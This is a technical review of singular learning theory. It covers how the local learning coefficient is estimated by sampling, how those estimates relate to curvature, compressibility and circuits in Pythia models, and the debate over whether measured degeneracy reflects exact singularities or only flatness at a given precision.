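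A cell may not fit inside the region even if its volume is no larger. For the loss (u+v)² with ε = 0.0001, the acceptable band has an area of about 0.04, the same as a square with sides of 0.2. But the band is only about 0.014 wide, so the square would stick out far on both sides. In a grid aligned with the individual weights, cells must therefore be smaller than the volume of a diagonal valley suggests.

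Urdshals and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at checkpoints from training steps 2,000 to 90,000. For each checkpoint, they estimated the LLC and found the smallest number of rounding levels that kept the increase in loss within 0.5. This tolerance is generous, since it allows the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct next token to fall by about 39%.

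Checkpoints with higher estimated LLCs needed more levels. Straight lines fitted this relationship closely (R² of at least 0.98), though the fits left out some checkpoints. The informal formula predicts that the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of levels, rises linearly with the LLC, but the fits described in the results use the number of levels itself. The two relationships can look similar over a limited range, so the fits support the general trend more than the exact formula.

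Other forms of compression gave weaker or mixed results:

| Change to the model | Result as the estimated LLC rose |
|---|---|
| Rounding the weights | More levels needed, close to a straight line over much of training |
| Replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones | Mostly less compressible, but the 6.9-billion-parameter model levelled off late in training |
| Adding noise in proportion to each weight | Mostly less noise tolerated |
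| Adding equally large noise to all weights | No simple pattern, probably because weight sizes changed during training |
| Removing attention heads, then retraining | Loss curves too irregular for a comparison with the LLC |

Training time confounds all these comparisons. As training went on, the estimated LLC mostly rose and the models became harder to compress. Plotting compressibility against the training step instead of the LLC gives similar curves, so any other quantity that rises steadily during training might fit well. All the Pythia models also saw the same data in the same order.

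The experiments support a link between the estimated LLC and compressibility, but they do not test whether the LLC is linked to algorithm length, because no one knows the full algorithms that these models implement. A direct test would compare networks that solve the same task using known algorithms of different lengths, with architecture, loss and amount of training held constant.

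## How is degeneracy measured in a trained network?

The LLC depends on how a volume shrinks, and nobody can measure that volume directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Researchers instead change the trained weights at random and record how much the loss rises. A small rise means the weights can move in many directions with little effect on the loss, so the solution is highly degenerate.

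### From volume to average loss

The standard estimator, from Lau and colleagues, is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of parameters sampled near w* − loss at w*).

Here w* is the trained parameter setting and n is the number of training examples. The sampling procedure draws each setting w with a probability density proportional to

exp(−nβ·L(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖²),

where L is the training loss and ‖w − w*‖ is the distance from the trained weights. The inverse temperature β sets how strongly the sampling favours low loss, and the localisation strength γ sets how strongly it favours weights close to w*.

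We can see why this gives λ if we ignore γ and assume that w* is a minimum. If the volume within tolerance ε is proportional to ε^λ, the average loss of the samples exceeds the minimum by λ/(nβ), and multiplying this excess by nβ gives λ. For the losses w² and w⁴, the average excess is 1/(2nβ) and 1/(4nβ), so λ is 1/2 and 1/4, which are the correct values.

Lau and colleagues set β to 1/log n. Watanabe proved that at this temperature the average of n times the loss agrees, to leading order, with the Bayesian complexity score that contains λ log n. With a million examples, nβ is about 72,000, so a solution with λ = 1,000 gives samples whose average loss is about 0.014 above the minimum. The estimate describes the landscape at roughly that tolerance rather than in the limit of zero tolerance, which is what λ describes.

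The multiplicity m also affects the estimate, because the effect of the logarithm in the volume formula shrinks slowly as nβ grows. For the cross u²v², with both parameters between −1 and 1 and nβ = 10,000, the estimate is about 0.41 instead of 0.5, even with perfect sampling.

### Sampling near a solution

Lau and colleagues draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with added noise. Starting from w*, each step changes the weights by

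−(η/2)·[nβ·gradient + γ(w − w*)] + noise,

where η is the step size. The gradient comes from a small random batch of data and moves the weights downhill. The γ term pulls them back towards w*. The noise is Gaussian, with variance η for each weight. A step costs about as much as a step of ordinary training.

Sampling starts at w*, where the loss is low, so including the first samples would make the average loss too low. Researchers therefore discard samples until the loss levels off. Lau and colleagues discarded the first 90% of each run in their main tests.

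The result depends on several settings:

| Setting | If it is too low | If it is too high |
|---|---|---|
| Step size η | The samples don't spread out in time, and the estimate is too low | Numerical errors make the estimate too high or the run diverge |
| Number of steps | The estimate is too low | The extra steps only waste computing time |
| Localisation γ | The samples may reach regions of lower loss, which can make the estimate negative | The pull towards w* outweighs the loss, so the samples don't reflect the landscape |
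| Inverse temperature β | The estimate misses weakly curved directions | Sampling becomes harder, because steep directions require small steps |

Lau and colleagues found that the step size matters most. They had to tune it separately for networks of different sizes, from 5 × 10⁻⁷ for about a thousand parameters down to 2 × 10⁻⁸ for 100 million.

LLC estimates can be negative even though the true LLC cannot. Suppose the loss is ½(u − 0.05)² and training stopped at u = 0, where the loss is only 0.00125 above its minimum. With nβ = 1,000 and weak localisation, the estimate is about −0.75 instead of the true value of 0.5, because most samples have a lower loss than the starting point. This matters in practice because training usually stops near a minimum rather than exactly at one.

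### Tests on networks with known LLCs

Researchers can check the estimator on deep linear networks, whose exact LLCs can be derived algebraically. Lau and colleagues randomly generated about 550 of these networks, each with roughly a thousand to 100 million parameters, and their estimates closely matched the theoretical values. However, they compared the estimates with Aoyagi's formula for the lowest LLC, so the true values at the points they sampled could have been higher.

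Hitchcock and Hoogland removed this ambiguity by constructing solutions whose LLCs they could calculate. They also explained why existing theory does not guarantee that the sampling works. The usual proofs assume that the gradient grows at most linearly with distance from some point. In a linear network with N layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N, so the gradient grows faster than linearly when N is at least 2.

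On the loss w⁴, a step size that works near the minimum can diverge farther away. The gradient is 4w³, so with a step size of 0.01, one downhill step takes w = 1 to 0.96, which is closer to the minimum. From w = 10, the same rule overshoots to −30, and the next step goes to 1,050. Random noise could eventually push a long sampling run into the region where this happens. Runs that start at a solution often give good estimates anyway, and Hitchcock and Hoogland describe the reason as an open problem.

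They compared five sampling methods on networks with about 100,000 to 100 million parameters, at solutions with the lowest possible LLC. Every method had an average relative error close to zero at some step size. But a large share of plain SGLD runs diverged at the step sizes where the average was accurate. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD, two variants that adapt the step for each weight, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and varied less between runs. They were also better at ranking networks by LLC, which matters because many studies use only relative changes.

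Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer RMSPropSGLD because its failures are obvious. When the step size is too large, its estimates can exceed the theoretical maximum of d/2 by orders of magnitude, while AdamSGLD gets worse gradually and without clear warning signs. When they estimated the LLCs of single attention heads in a small language model during training, RMSPropSGLD gave consistent curves, while plain SGLD gave inconsistent curves and sometimes plausible but wrong values. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* used the same kind of adaptive sampling for its estimates on the Pythia models.

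The errors also depended on how degenerate the solution was. In further tests on networks of up to about 10,000 parameters, plain SGLD underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate solutions but was accurate at typical ones. The two adaptive methods overestimated it at typical solutions. Either bias would exaggerate the difference in LLC between a more and a less degenerate solution, so the estimates are more reliable for ranking two solutions than for measuring the difference between them.

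### What the estimate counts near a quadratic minimum

When the loss near w* is quadratic, the estimate has an exact formula. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, write it as

λ̂ = ½ × the sum over all directions of nβμ / (nβμ + γ),

where μ is the curvature in each direction. A direction with zero curvature adds nothing, and one with very high curvature adds almost 1/2. In between, the contribution depends on the settings. If nβ/γ = 10,000, a curvature of 1 adds 0.49995, a curvature of 0.0001 adds 0.25, and a curvature of 0.000001 adds about 0.005.

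The estimate is therefore a soft count of the directions with curvature above about γ/(nβ). Raising β or lowering γ lowers this threshold, so the count includes directions with weaker curvature. If all the curvatures are far below the threshold, the formula reduces to nβ/(2γ) times their sum, so the estimate measures total curvature rather than counting directions.

Whether the directions below the threshold are exactly flat is a separate question, which the estimate alone can't answer.

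### How far do the samples move in a large model?

Ji and colleagues studied all 154 saved training checkpoints of Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. Each of its 16 layers has eight attention heads and one MLP (a small feedforward network), for a total of 144 components.

They first tested how far plain SGLD moves the weights with a standard software library's settings (γ = 100 and nβ = 636). At each of four checkpoints, they did two 160-step runs for each of five components and two for the whole model. The weights moved by a median of about three times their typical size at a step size of 10⁻⁵, and about seven times at 10⁻⁴. In all 48 runs, the model's final predictions differed substantially from the original ones.

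The noise causes most of this movement. After 160 steps of size 10⁻⁵, it alone shifts each weight by about √(160 × 10⁻⁵) = 0.04, more than the size of a typical weight. The gradient was much weaker than the noise, but it still fine-tuned the model on the test data. As a result, the average loss fell below its starting value, and the estimate was negative in at least 21 of the 24 cases.

Stronger localisation did not solve the problem. To keep the changes to about 5% of a typical weight, γ must be about 700,000. At that strength, the samples reflect little except the pull towards w*, which overwhelms the effect of the loss.

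This result is a reason for caution in treating large-model estimates as local measurements, but it doesn't show that all of them are wrong. The runs were short, they used plain SGLD rather than an adaptive variant, and the loss covered only one narrow task. Even estimates from samples that moved far correlated across checkpoints (0.46 after adjustments) with how accurately researchers could read one task variable from the model's internal activity. But changes in the estimates between neighbouring checkpoints were almost uncorrelated with changes in that accuracy (0.02).

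Ji and colleagues measured degeneracy by making small random changes to one component at a time and keeping only those that nearly preserved the model's predictions. They replaced the usual loss with the difference between the changed model's predictions and those of the original checkpoint, so the checkpoint was an exact minimum and the estimates could not be negative.

The loss matched its quadratic approximation to within 0.04% for changes of about 2.5% of a typical weight, so the quadratic formula could replace most of the sampling. When Ji and colleagues applied the formula to each component's full range of curvatures, the count never levelled off, because the curvatures have no gap separating constrained directions from free ones. The count grew about fourfold with each tenfold increase in the ratio that plays the role of nβ/γ, up to a ratio of a million, and faster beyond that.

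### Does the geometry match what components do?

The Pythia-1B study tested whether components that matter more for a computation also have more tightly constrained weights. This required a computation that the researchers understood independently of the geometry, so they chose bracket matching, in which the model must predict the right closing bracket in a string of nested brackets of four types.

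By the end of training, the model's top prediction was correct at 59.5% of the positions where a closing bracket came next. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are usually legal there too. Among the four closing brackets alone, it ranked the right one first 86% of the time.

Ji and colleagues identified a circuit of 26 components that carries out the task in five stages. The stages encode each bracket, track which brackets are open, look up the type needed, convert it into the matching closing bracket, and shape the final prediction. To test this account, they removed the directions that record the open brackets from the components that write them, which cut accuracy on new strings from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing the same number of random directions left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%.

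They then compared each component's geometry with its causal effect, meaning how much the predictions change when its output is set to zero. They used three measures:

- The **Fisher trace** is the sum of the curvatures over all the component's weights.
- The **soft count** is the quadratic formula at a high setting of nβ/γ.
- The **gain sensitivity** is how strongly the predictions respond when the component's whole output grows or shrinks slightly.

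The table shows how changes in each measure between neighbouring checkpoints correlated with changes in causal effect. Each value is the median partial rank correlation across the 144 components. This correlation compares the order of the changes after adjusting for the model's loss on the task, the size of the weights and the training step.

| Measure | With the component's own effect | With the typical effect across all components | With the effect of a random other component |
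|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Soft count | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Gain sensitivity | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Changes in a component's Fisher trace had a correlation of 0.51 with changes in its effect, and the correlation was positive for 97% of components. This gives some support to the link between geometry and function, but most of the agreement reflects a trend that the whole model shares, because a component's Fisher trace followed the typical effect across the model almost as closely as it followed the component's own effect. The levels of the two quantities had a partial correlation of only 0.15.

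The soft count is more specific to each component, but it hardly followed the growth of the circuit. Its correlation was 0.47 for the 118 components outside the circuit and 0.09 for the 26 inside. Ji and colleagues explain that circuit components grow stronger along directions that are already constrained. For example, suppose a component multiplies its input by a weight θ = 1, and later layers multiply the result by s. There is one constrained direction, so the effective dimension is λ = 1/2 for any non-zero s, but the component's importance, measured by the effect of setting θ to zero, grows like s².

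Gain sensitivity had by far the strongest correlation. This is less surprising, because scaling a component's output down slightly partially removes the component.

At the final checkpoint, a sampled LLC estimate ranked the components in much the same order as their causal effects (correlation 0.64). It was also almost perfectly correlated with the Fisher trace (0.997), so at this setting it added little information beyond ordinary curvature. On brackets in natural text, the correlation with causal effects fell to 0.16. Changing all weights by the same absolute amount, instead of in proportion to their typical size, raised the two correlations with causal effects to 0.86 and 0.56. These finite-precision estimates therefore depended on the choice of units, although the exact LLC would not.

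Adding up the estimates for single components can also count the same constraint twice. For the loss (u+v)², λ is 1/2 whether one weight varies or both do, so adding the two single-weight values gives 1 instead of 1/2. The quadratic formula implies that the estimate for a group never exceeds the sum of its members' estimates. For the eight attention heads in the first layer, the group estimate was 5.8% lower than the sum.

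### Measuring one direction at a time

A different method measures individual directions and needs no sampling. *Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) defines a dead direction as one along which the Fisher information falls to zero as the weights approach a solution. If the loss rises like t^(2k) at distance t from the solution along a direction, the Fisher information along it rises like t^(2(k−1)). Doubling t therefore leaves the Fisher information unchanged when k = 1, multiplies it by 4 when k = 2 and by 16 when k = 3. This growth rate gives the order k, and the direction's own contribution to λ is 1/(2k).

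For example, in the network w²x with target 0, the derivative of the output with respect to w is 2wx, so the Fisher information is proportional to w². This gives k = 2 and a contribution of 1/4, which is the correct value of λ for the loss w⁴.

The original method follows the network as it approaches a solution during training and assumes that the dead direction lies along the same coordinate in every layer. *Measuring Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) removes both requirements. Its method starts from one saved checkpoint and looks for combinations of a layer's inputs that barely vary, or combinations of its outputs that barely affect the loss. It then moves the weights away from the checkpoint along that direction and measures how fast the Fisher information grows.

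Shirodkar tested this on structures whose order is known from theory. If all the weights into and out of a hidden unit are zero, the order for moving both sets together should be 2 when the unit's nonlinearity is GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, and 3 when it is squared ReLU. In image classifiers trained on 100 classes of photographs, the measured orders were about 2.0 and 3.0. In trained linear networks with three, four and five layers, where the order should equal the number of layers, the measured orders were 3.00, 4.02 and 5.07.

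The orders alone do not always give the LLC. At the centre of the cross u²v², for example, the diagonal direction has k = 2 and contributes 1/4, but the LLC is 1/2. The calculation must also account for how the lines of solutions cross. Shirodkar's rules for combining directions gave the exact LLC in twelve small cases, but they fail for linear networks with wide layers. Shirodkar still recommends sampling to estimate the overall LLC in such cases.

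The method can also miss degeneracy, because it measures only the directions that its search step finds, and a random direction will almost always look ordinary. According to Shirodkar, clean dead directions form only once a network starts to compress what it has learned, and standard language-model pretraining mostly doesn't reach that stage. The optimiser also matters, since a standard version of Muon left no direction with a clear order in one deep transformer.

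Shirodkar also compared sampled LLC estimates with a total similar to the quadratic formula, using networks trained with seven optimisers. Across parts of these networks, the rank correlation was 0.82 for MLPs and 0.79 for attention. A simple count of rank or dead units reached only 0.29. Like the Pythia-1B results, this suggests that sampled estimates mostly reflect curvature.

### Can these methods separate out generic symmetries?

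The LLC estimator cannot distinguish directions that are flat because of the architecture from directions that are flat because of particular weights or data. It returns a single number, and neither kind of direction adds to it. The same is true of the Fisher trace. Measuring one attention head at a time doesn't separate the two kinds either, because the head's query–key and value–output symmetries remain when all its matrices vary together.

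Subtracting the exact LLCs of two ordinary solutions of the same network cancels the part due to generic symmetry, but subtracting estimates does not always do so. For example, the loss (aw − 1)² has curvature 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1), while λ is 1/2 at both points. If nβ/γ = 1, the quadratic formula gives about 0.40 at the first point and 0.50 at the second. If nβ/γ = 100, it gives about 0.50 at both. A generic symmetry can therefore make two equally degenerate solutions look different when nβ/γ is low.

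For ReLU networks, researchers can also check whether an estimate is well below (d − k)/2, the bound that rescaling alone sets for k hidden units. But poor sampling or weakly curved directions can make the estimate too low.

Shirodkar's newer method is the only one of these meant to classify each direction. It labels a direction a symmetry if the Fisher information stays near zero along the whole path, and a true singularity if the Fisher information grows at a clear rate. Shirodkar fine-tuned the image model DINOv2 on small photographs, and no hidden unit had died. The dead directions came from the architecture, including one from the normalisation layers and others from rotations of the query and key matrices.

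Curved symmetries make this classification harder. In the network awx, moving from (1, 1) to (1 + t, 1 − t) changes the product aw to 1 − t², so the loss (aw − 1)² rises like t⁴. The direction appears to have order 2, even though following the curve aw = 1 would keep the loss at zero. Shirodkar separates curved symmetries from true singularities by the size of the Fisher information, because in DINOv2 it was at least ten thousand times smaller along such symmetries than along an ordinary direction. This rule is empirical and can fail. In the two-weight network, the Fisher information along the straight path from (1, 1) equals that along the path where both weights grow equally from zero, which Shirodkar would classify as a true singularity.

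Shirodkar's method also uses the label "symmetry" for more than generic symmetries. It includes the shift of outgoing weight between two identical hidden units, a direction that is free only where the units match. Directions along the weights on an unused input would look equally flat. A flat reading at one checkpoint therefore does not show that the architecture is the cause. To test that, researchers have to measure the same direction at other weights and on other data.

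## Are the measured degeneracies exact, or only flat at a given precision?

Sampling estimates cannot distinguish an exactly flat direction from one that curves too weakly to detect, but the exact LLC is affected by even the slightest curvature. Researchers disagree about how much the degeneracy they measure reflects the exact value.

### A rarely used input

Suppose a linear regression predicts ux₁ + vx₂, where x₁ has mean zero and average square 1. The second input, x₂, marks a rare event independent of x₁. It is 1 in one example out of 20,000 and 0 in the rest. If a and b are the errors in the two weights, the loss is a² + 0.00005b². Both squared terms count in the limit, so λ = 1. If the event never happened, v would not affect the loss and λ would be 1/2.

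The curvature in the direction of v is 0.0001. By the quadratic formula, the amount this direction adds to the estimate λ̂ depends on nβ/γ, the precision of the estimate. This precision is the inverse temperature nβ multiplied by 1/γ, the squared radius within which the localisation term keeps the samples.

| How often x₂ = 1 | Added to λ̂ at precision 1,000 | Added to λ̂ at precision 1,000,000 | Added to λ |
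|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.045 | 0.495 | 1/2 |
| 1 in 20 | 0.495 | 0.500 | 1/2 |

The rare input is almost indistinguishable from an unused one at the lower precision and from a common one at the higher precision.

The volume of good solutions changes in the same way. If a and b range from −1 to 1, a tolerance ε well above 0.00005 leaves b free, and the acceptable region is a band whose area shrinks like √ε. Well below 0.00005, the region is an ellipse whose area shrinks like ε. With n examples, we can detect differences in loss of about 1/n, so the change comes at around 20,000 examples, when we expect the rare event to have occurred about once. For a learner with 1,000 examples, the exact value λ = 1 overstates how many weights the data constrain.

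### A network that learns zero

The mathematician Dmitry Vaintrob argues in *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* that this gap between λ̂ and λ is normal in neural networks, and often enormous. (SLT is singular learning theory.) To give the theory a favourable test, Vaintrob chose a network with a genuine singularity. It has one input, 128 tanh units and no biases, and it computes

a₁·tanh(b₁x) + … + a₁₂₈·tanh(b₁₂₈x).

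The inputs follow a normal distribution with variance 1, and the correct output is always 0. Vaintrob calculated the population loss by numerical integration, so n only sets the tolerance, which is about 1/n, and is not a number of actual samples.

The argument runs as follows:

1. If all 128 outgoing weights are zero, the output is zero whatever the incoming weights are. This solution puts 128 constraints on the 256 parameters, which gives λ = 64. Vaintrob took this upper bound to be the exact value.
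2. Any output of the network is a weighted sum of Hermite polynomials, a standard family of curves, or modes, suited to normally distributed inputs. The loss is the sum of the squares of these weights, which are called Hermite coefficients. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), only the odd-numbered modes appear.
3. The coefficients shrink quickly because tanh is very smooth. For random networks with incoming weights between −1 and 1, the squared coefficient of mode k falls roughly like exp(−π√k).
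4. Mode k therefore has no noticeable effect on the loss until n reaches about exp(π√k). Each mode that does have an effect adds at most 1/2 to λ̂.

The hundredth odd mode is k = 199, for which exp(π√k) is about 10¹⁹. If the number of examples n is smaller than that, fewer than 100 modes matter and λ̂ stays below 50. With a million examples, only about ten modes matter.

The number of modes that matter grows like the square of log n. Vaintrob conjectured that λ̂ grows in the same way until it reaches its limit. A sampling experiment produced a curve of this shape, but Vaintrob warned that the measurement could be flawed because sampling at such small tolerances is unreliable. If the conjecture is right, the Bayesian complexity penalty grows like the cube of log n over this range, rather than in proportion to log n as in Watanabe's formula.

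### The correct limit is much lower

Benjamin Gerraty, a doctoral student in singular learning theory at the University of Melbourne, pointed out that the true λ of this network is far below 64. Watanabe emailed Vaintrob with the same correction, and Vaintrob accepted it in the comments on the post. The exact formula appears in Watanabe (2026), *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning*. For H hidden units, with q equal to √H rounded down, it is

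λ = (H + q² + q)/(4q + 2).

For 128 units, q = 11 and λ = 260/46, or about 5.65.

The lower value comes from solutions where the incoming and outgoing weights both contribute to making the output small. Requiring all the incoming weights to be smaller than t multiplies the available volume by about t¹²⁸, but it also shrinks the parts of the output proportional to x, x³ and x⁵ by factors of t, t³ and t⁵, and so on. The higher powers then fall within the tolerance, and the outgoing weights have to cancel only the lower ones. The best compromise is t ≈ ε^(1/46), which leaves 11 powers to cancel and gives λ ≈ 5.65.

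Kurumadani describes this kind of calculation as shopping on a budget, which here is the number of incoming weights, 128. The successive powers take 1, 3, 5 and so on from that budget. The first 11 take 121 in total, and the remaining 7 covers 7/23 of the twelfth, which takes 23. The total is about 11.3 powers, and λ is half of that.

Vaintrob replied that the correction does not change the fundamental issue, and Gerraty found this plausible. However, the correction makes a large difference for the 128-unit network. The table uses the decay law exp(−π√k) to estimate how large n must be before enough modes matter for λ̂ to reach λ.

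| Network | λ | Odd modes needed | n at which the last of them matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 units, original value | 64 | 128 | About 10²² |
| 128 units, exact value | 5.65 | 12 | A few million |
| 10,000 units, exact value | 50 | 100 | About 10¹⁹ |

These figures are rough because they ignore constant factors, but in Vaintrob's example, counting modes no longer rules out reaching the limit with a realistic amount of data. It still rules this out for a much wider network of the same kind.

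Gerraty also objected to the claim that the argument applies to other networks. If we replace tanh with the identity function, the output is (a₁b₁ + … + a₁₂₈b₁₂₈)x, which has only one mode. Then λ is 1/2 for any number of hidden units, so a wider network needs no more data to reach the limit. For further examples, Gerraty cited Aoyagi (2025), *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, which extends the formulas for linear networks to some networks with ReLU units or a softmax output.

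Vaintrob agreed about linear networks, which the original post had already treated as an exception. The post also notes that the coefficients shrink less steeply for functions with a kink, such as ReLU. The extreme numbers therefore depend on smooth units like tanh, whose power series has many terms.

### Do singularities matter in wide networks?

Watanabe's paper compares two ways of training a wide tanh network whose target is zero. The model is regular if the incoming weights stay fixed at random values and only the outgoing weights are trained, and singular if both sets are trained. With 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 hidden units, the expected error on new data after n training examples is about 500,000/n for the regular model and at most about 13,737/n for the singular one, although the singular model trains twice as many weights.

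This advantage is large, but it describes the leading term as n grows, with n much larger than the number of hidden units. The theorem does not establish how much data the advantage requires. For networks with one output and many inputs, the bound for the singular model is too loose to show any advantage.

The regular model can approach its limit slowly too. In Watanabe's derivation, each direction adds ½·nν/(nν + 1) per output to n times the error, where ν is the average square of the direction's effect on the output. This is the same kind of soft count as in the regression example. With one input and 128 tanh units, most of the ν values are tiny, so the regular model would also stay far below its limit of 64. The slow approach therefore comes from weakly curved directions, which a model can have with or without a singularity.

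### What Vaintrob keeps and what he rejects

Vaintrob accepts most of the practical programme built on singular learning theory. He agrees that the volume of low-loss parameters governs generalisation in Bayesian learning, that solutions which generalise well tend to occupy larger volumes, and that λ̂ measures this volume at a chosen tolerance. He also thinks the geometry of low-loss regions can help researchers interpret networks.

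He rejects the claim that λ̂ mainly reflects the geometry of a singularity, and therefore objects to calling it a "learning coefficient". He makes exceptions for highly symmetric tasks on linear or shallow quadratic models, and for models with around 20 parameters or fewer. He does not propose returning to counting Hessian eigenvalues. When all the weights in the tanh network are zero, every eigenvalue is zero, so curvature at that point cannot explain how the volume shrinks.

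An earlier essay by Vaintrob, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, argues more generally that exact singularities are fragile unless the architecture guarantees them, because almost any small change to the loss removes them. Real tasks constantly introduce such changes, for example when a network can only approximate the function it is learning. Vaintrob concedes that this argument is weak on its own, since many theories with poor worst-case guarantees work well in practice.

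The essay therefore also gives examples, including the factorisation of a weight matrix into two smaller ones. For the 4 × 4 linear network discussed earlier, λ is 7.5 for a target of rank 2 and 8 for a target of rank 4. Suppose the target has singular values (the strengths of its independent components) of 1, 1, 0.001 and 0.001. Its rank is 4, so λ is 8. But at tolerances well above 0.000001, it looks like a target of rank 2, and 7.5 is the more useful value.

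This works because a wide gap separates the large values from the small ones. In trained networks, however, most singular values of a weight matrix follow a power law, according to Vaintrob, with the i-th proportional to i^(−α) and α between about 0.3 and 0.5. If α = 0.5, the 500th and 501st values differ by only 0.1%, so no tolerance separates the components that clearly matter from those that clearly don't. Treating the smaller ones as zero gives the wrong growth rate for the complexity penalty, though Vaintrob states this result without including the calculation.

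His other example is modular addition. He cites a mean-field analysis that treats each neuron's weights as a random draw from a shared distribution, and its predictions matched experiments. In this account, each neuron adds a roughly fixed amount to the complexity penalty, given by an integral over the distribution. Unlike λ, which is always rational, this amount can be irrational.

### Can finite-precision estimates still be meaningful?

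In *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, Chen and Murfet (2025) develop a theory of what λ̂ measures in language models. They split the distribution of text into modes, which are patterns linking a context to what follows it, and rank them by strength. For a pair of tokens, the strength is the square root of the pair's probability. Removing the weak modes gives a simplified "effective" distribution.

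Chen and Murfet's main theorem compares the λ̂ obtained from the true distribution with the λ̂ from the effective one. The two are close if the model's log-probabilities and their gradients barely respond to the removed modes. In that case, λ̂ describes the loss landscape of the simplified data. Chen and Murfet compare the inverse temperature to a resolution dial. Raising it requires a better match, so weaker modes, such as rarer pairs of tokens, enter the measurement.

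This could also help explain why the estimator works on networks that haven't reached a minimum. A partly trained network's parameters are not a minimum of the population loss, but they may be closer to a minimum of the loss on the patterns the network has already learned. Chen and Murfet consider this more plausible than the alternative, but not a complete solution.

The theorem makes the demanding assumption that nβ times the largest curvature in the sampled region is less than γ. With the settings they used for a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters (nβ = 10 and γ = 300), every curvature would have to be below 30. They found no curvature measurements for large transformers, and a small image classifier in earlier work had a curvature of about 150. By the formula for a quadratic loss, the assumption also means that each direction adds less than 1/4 to λ̂, which is half its full contribution.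 The theorem therefore covers settings where λ̂ depends heavily on the size of the curvatures, as in the Pythia-1B study, where λ̂ almost exactly tracked the Fisher trace.

When a commenter suggested this paper as an answer to the critique, Vaintrob praised it but thought it addressed a separate issue. In his view, it simplifies the training signal and then studies the landscape in the same purely geometric way. He proposes instead using methods from statistical physics for systems with many interacting parts. In both approaches λ̂ depends on the resolution, but they differ on whether the geometry of a singularity explains its value at each resolution.

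A near-singularity can lower the measured λ̂ almost as much as an exact one. When two merged tanh units can fit their target perfectly, the loss rises like t⁴ as their incoming weights move a distance t apart, which adds 1/4 to λ. If the fit is slightly imperfect, the loss might instead rise like t⁴ + 0.0001t², which removes the singularity and makes the direction add 1/2. But with perfect sampling and weak localisation, λ̂ for this direction is about 0.27 at nβ = 1,000,000 and reaches 0.49 only at nβ = 10,000,000,000. Over a wide range of tolerances, the measurement is therefore closer to the 1/4 of the nearby singularity than to the true value of 1/2.

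Vaintrob accepts a version of this. He compares singularities to symmetries in physics, where researchers first understood many phase transitions in idealised symmetric models and later found the same behaviour in systems without the symmetry. He expects singularities to matter at fairly coarse tolerances and in small parts of a network, such as the few frequencies a network uses for modular addition. He thinks researchers would have to account for the many weakly curved directions in a large model before they could see such effects.

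Repeating the estimate at many inverse temperatures can test for this. If a nearby singularity controls the volume, λ̂ should level off over some range, as it does for the merged units. If the loss has directions at every scale of curvature, λ̂ should keep rising. In the Pythia-1B study, the quadratic count never levelled off, which favours Vaintrob's account for those components. But that calculation assumed a quadratic loss, so it could not have detected a t⁴ term. Chen and Murfet noted in 2025 that researchers had hardly studied the effect of inverse temperature in transformers beyond choosing a setting that worked.

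### Approximate flatness also has causes

If most measured degeneracy is only approximate, it could still come from the data. Changing the weight on the rare input barely affects the loss because the event is rare. If the event became a thousand times more common, the curvature would rise from 0.0001 to 0.1, and the direction would count almost fully even at a precision of 1,000. A direction from a generic symmetry would stay flat at any precision and on any data.

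Murfet's interest in how degeneracy differs between solutions does not require the degeneracies to be exact either. In his conversation with Filan, he attributed such differences to qualitatively different ways of modelling the true distribution. These different ways of modelling could also change how many directions are nearly flat.

Approximate flatness can be uninformative too. In Vaintrob's network, the high modes matter little mainly because tanh is smooth and the inputs follow a normal distribution. The target is always zero, so the flatness doesn't reflect anything the network has learned about the world. Depth can also produce approximate flatness. Vaintrob suggests that later layers may remove errors made by earlier ones, which would give a solution far from any singularity the same low loss as a singular one.

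Changing the precision can reverse which of two networks looks more degenerate. Suppose network A has 100 directions with curvature 1, while network B has 50 with curvature 1 and 100 with curvature 0.0001. All their other directions are exactly flat. At a precision of 1,000, λ̂ is about 50 for A and 30 for B, so B looks more degenerate. At a precision of 1,000,000, λ̂ stays at about 50 for A but rises to about 75 for B, so A looks more degenerate.

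## Does measured degeneracy change with the data?

In models simple enough to solve exactly, changing the data can change λ. For trained transformers, researchers have only finite-precision estimates, which also depend on curvature. The earliest experiments kept the data fixed and tracked the estimate during training. Later ones measured the same weights on different data, and in 2026 researchers began retraining networks on data chosen to change what the networks learn.

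### Plateaus in the LLC during training

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) estimates the LLC throughout the training of two small transformers. The first is a language model with two layers of eight attention heads each, no MLPs and about three million parameters. It learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text from the Pile, a large public collection of writing and code.

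The second model has about 50,000 parameters and solves regression problems. Each sequence contains pairs (x, y) that follow a new random linear rule with some noise, and the model must predict y for the next x. To do this well, it has to work out the rule from the earlier pairs, which is called in-context learning.

Hoogland and colleagues used plateaus in the curve of estimated LLCs as boundaries between stages, then looked for changes in behaviour and internal structure within each stage.

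| Model | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | Learned which token usually follows the current one |
| Language | 900–6,500 | Learned common sequences of three or four tokens and began to use word position |
| Language | 6,500–8,500 | Began to form heads that attend to the previous token |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | Formed induction heads and began in-context learning |
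| Language | After 17,000 | No major change found |
| Regression | 0–1,000 | Learned the best prediction that ignores the earlier pairs |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | Learned to use the earlier pairs |
| Regression | 40,000–320,000 (two stages) | Got worse on unusually large inputs |
| Regression | After 320,000 | No major change found |

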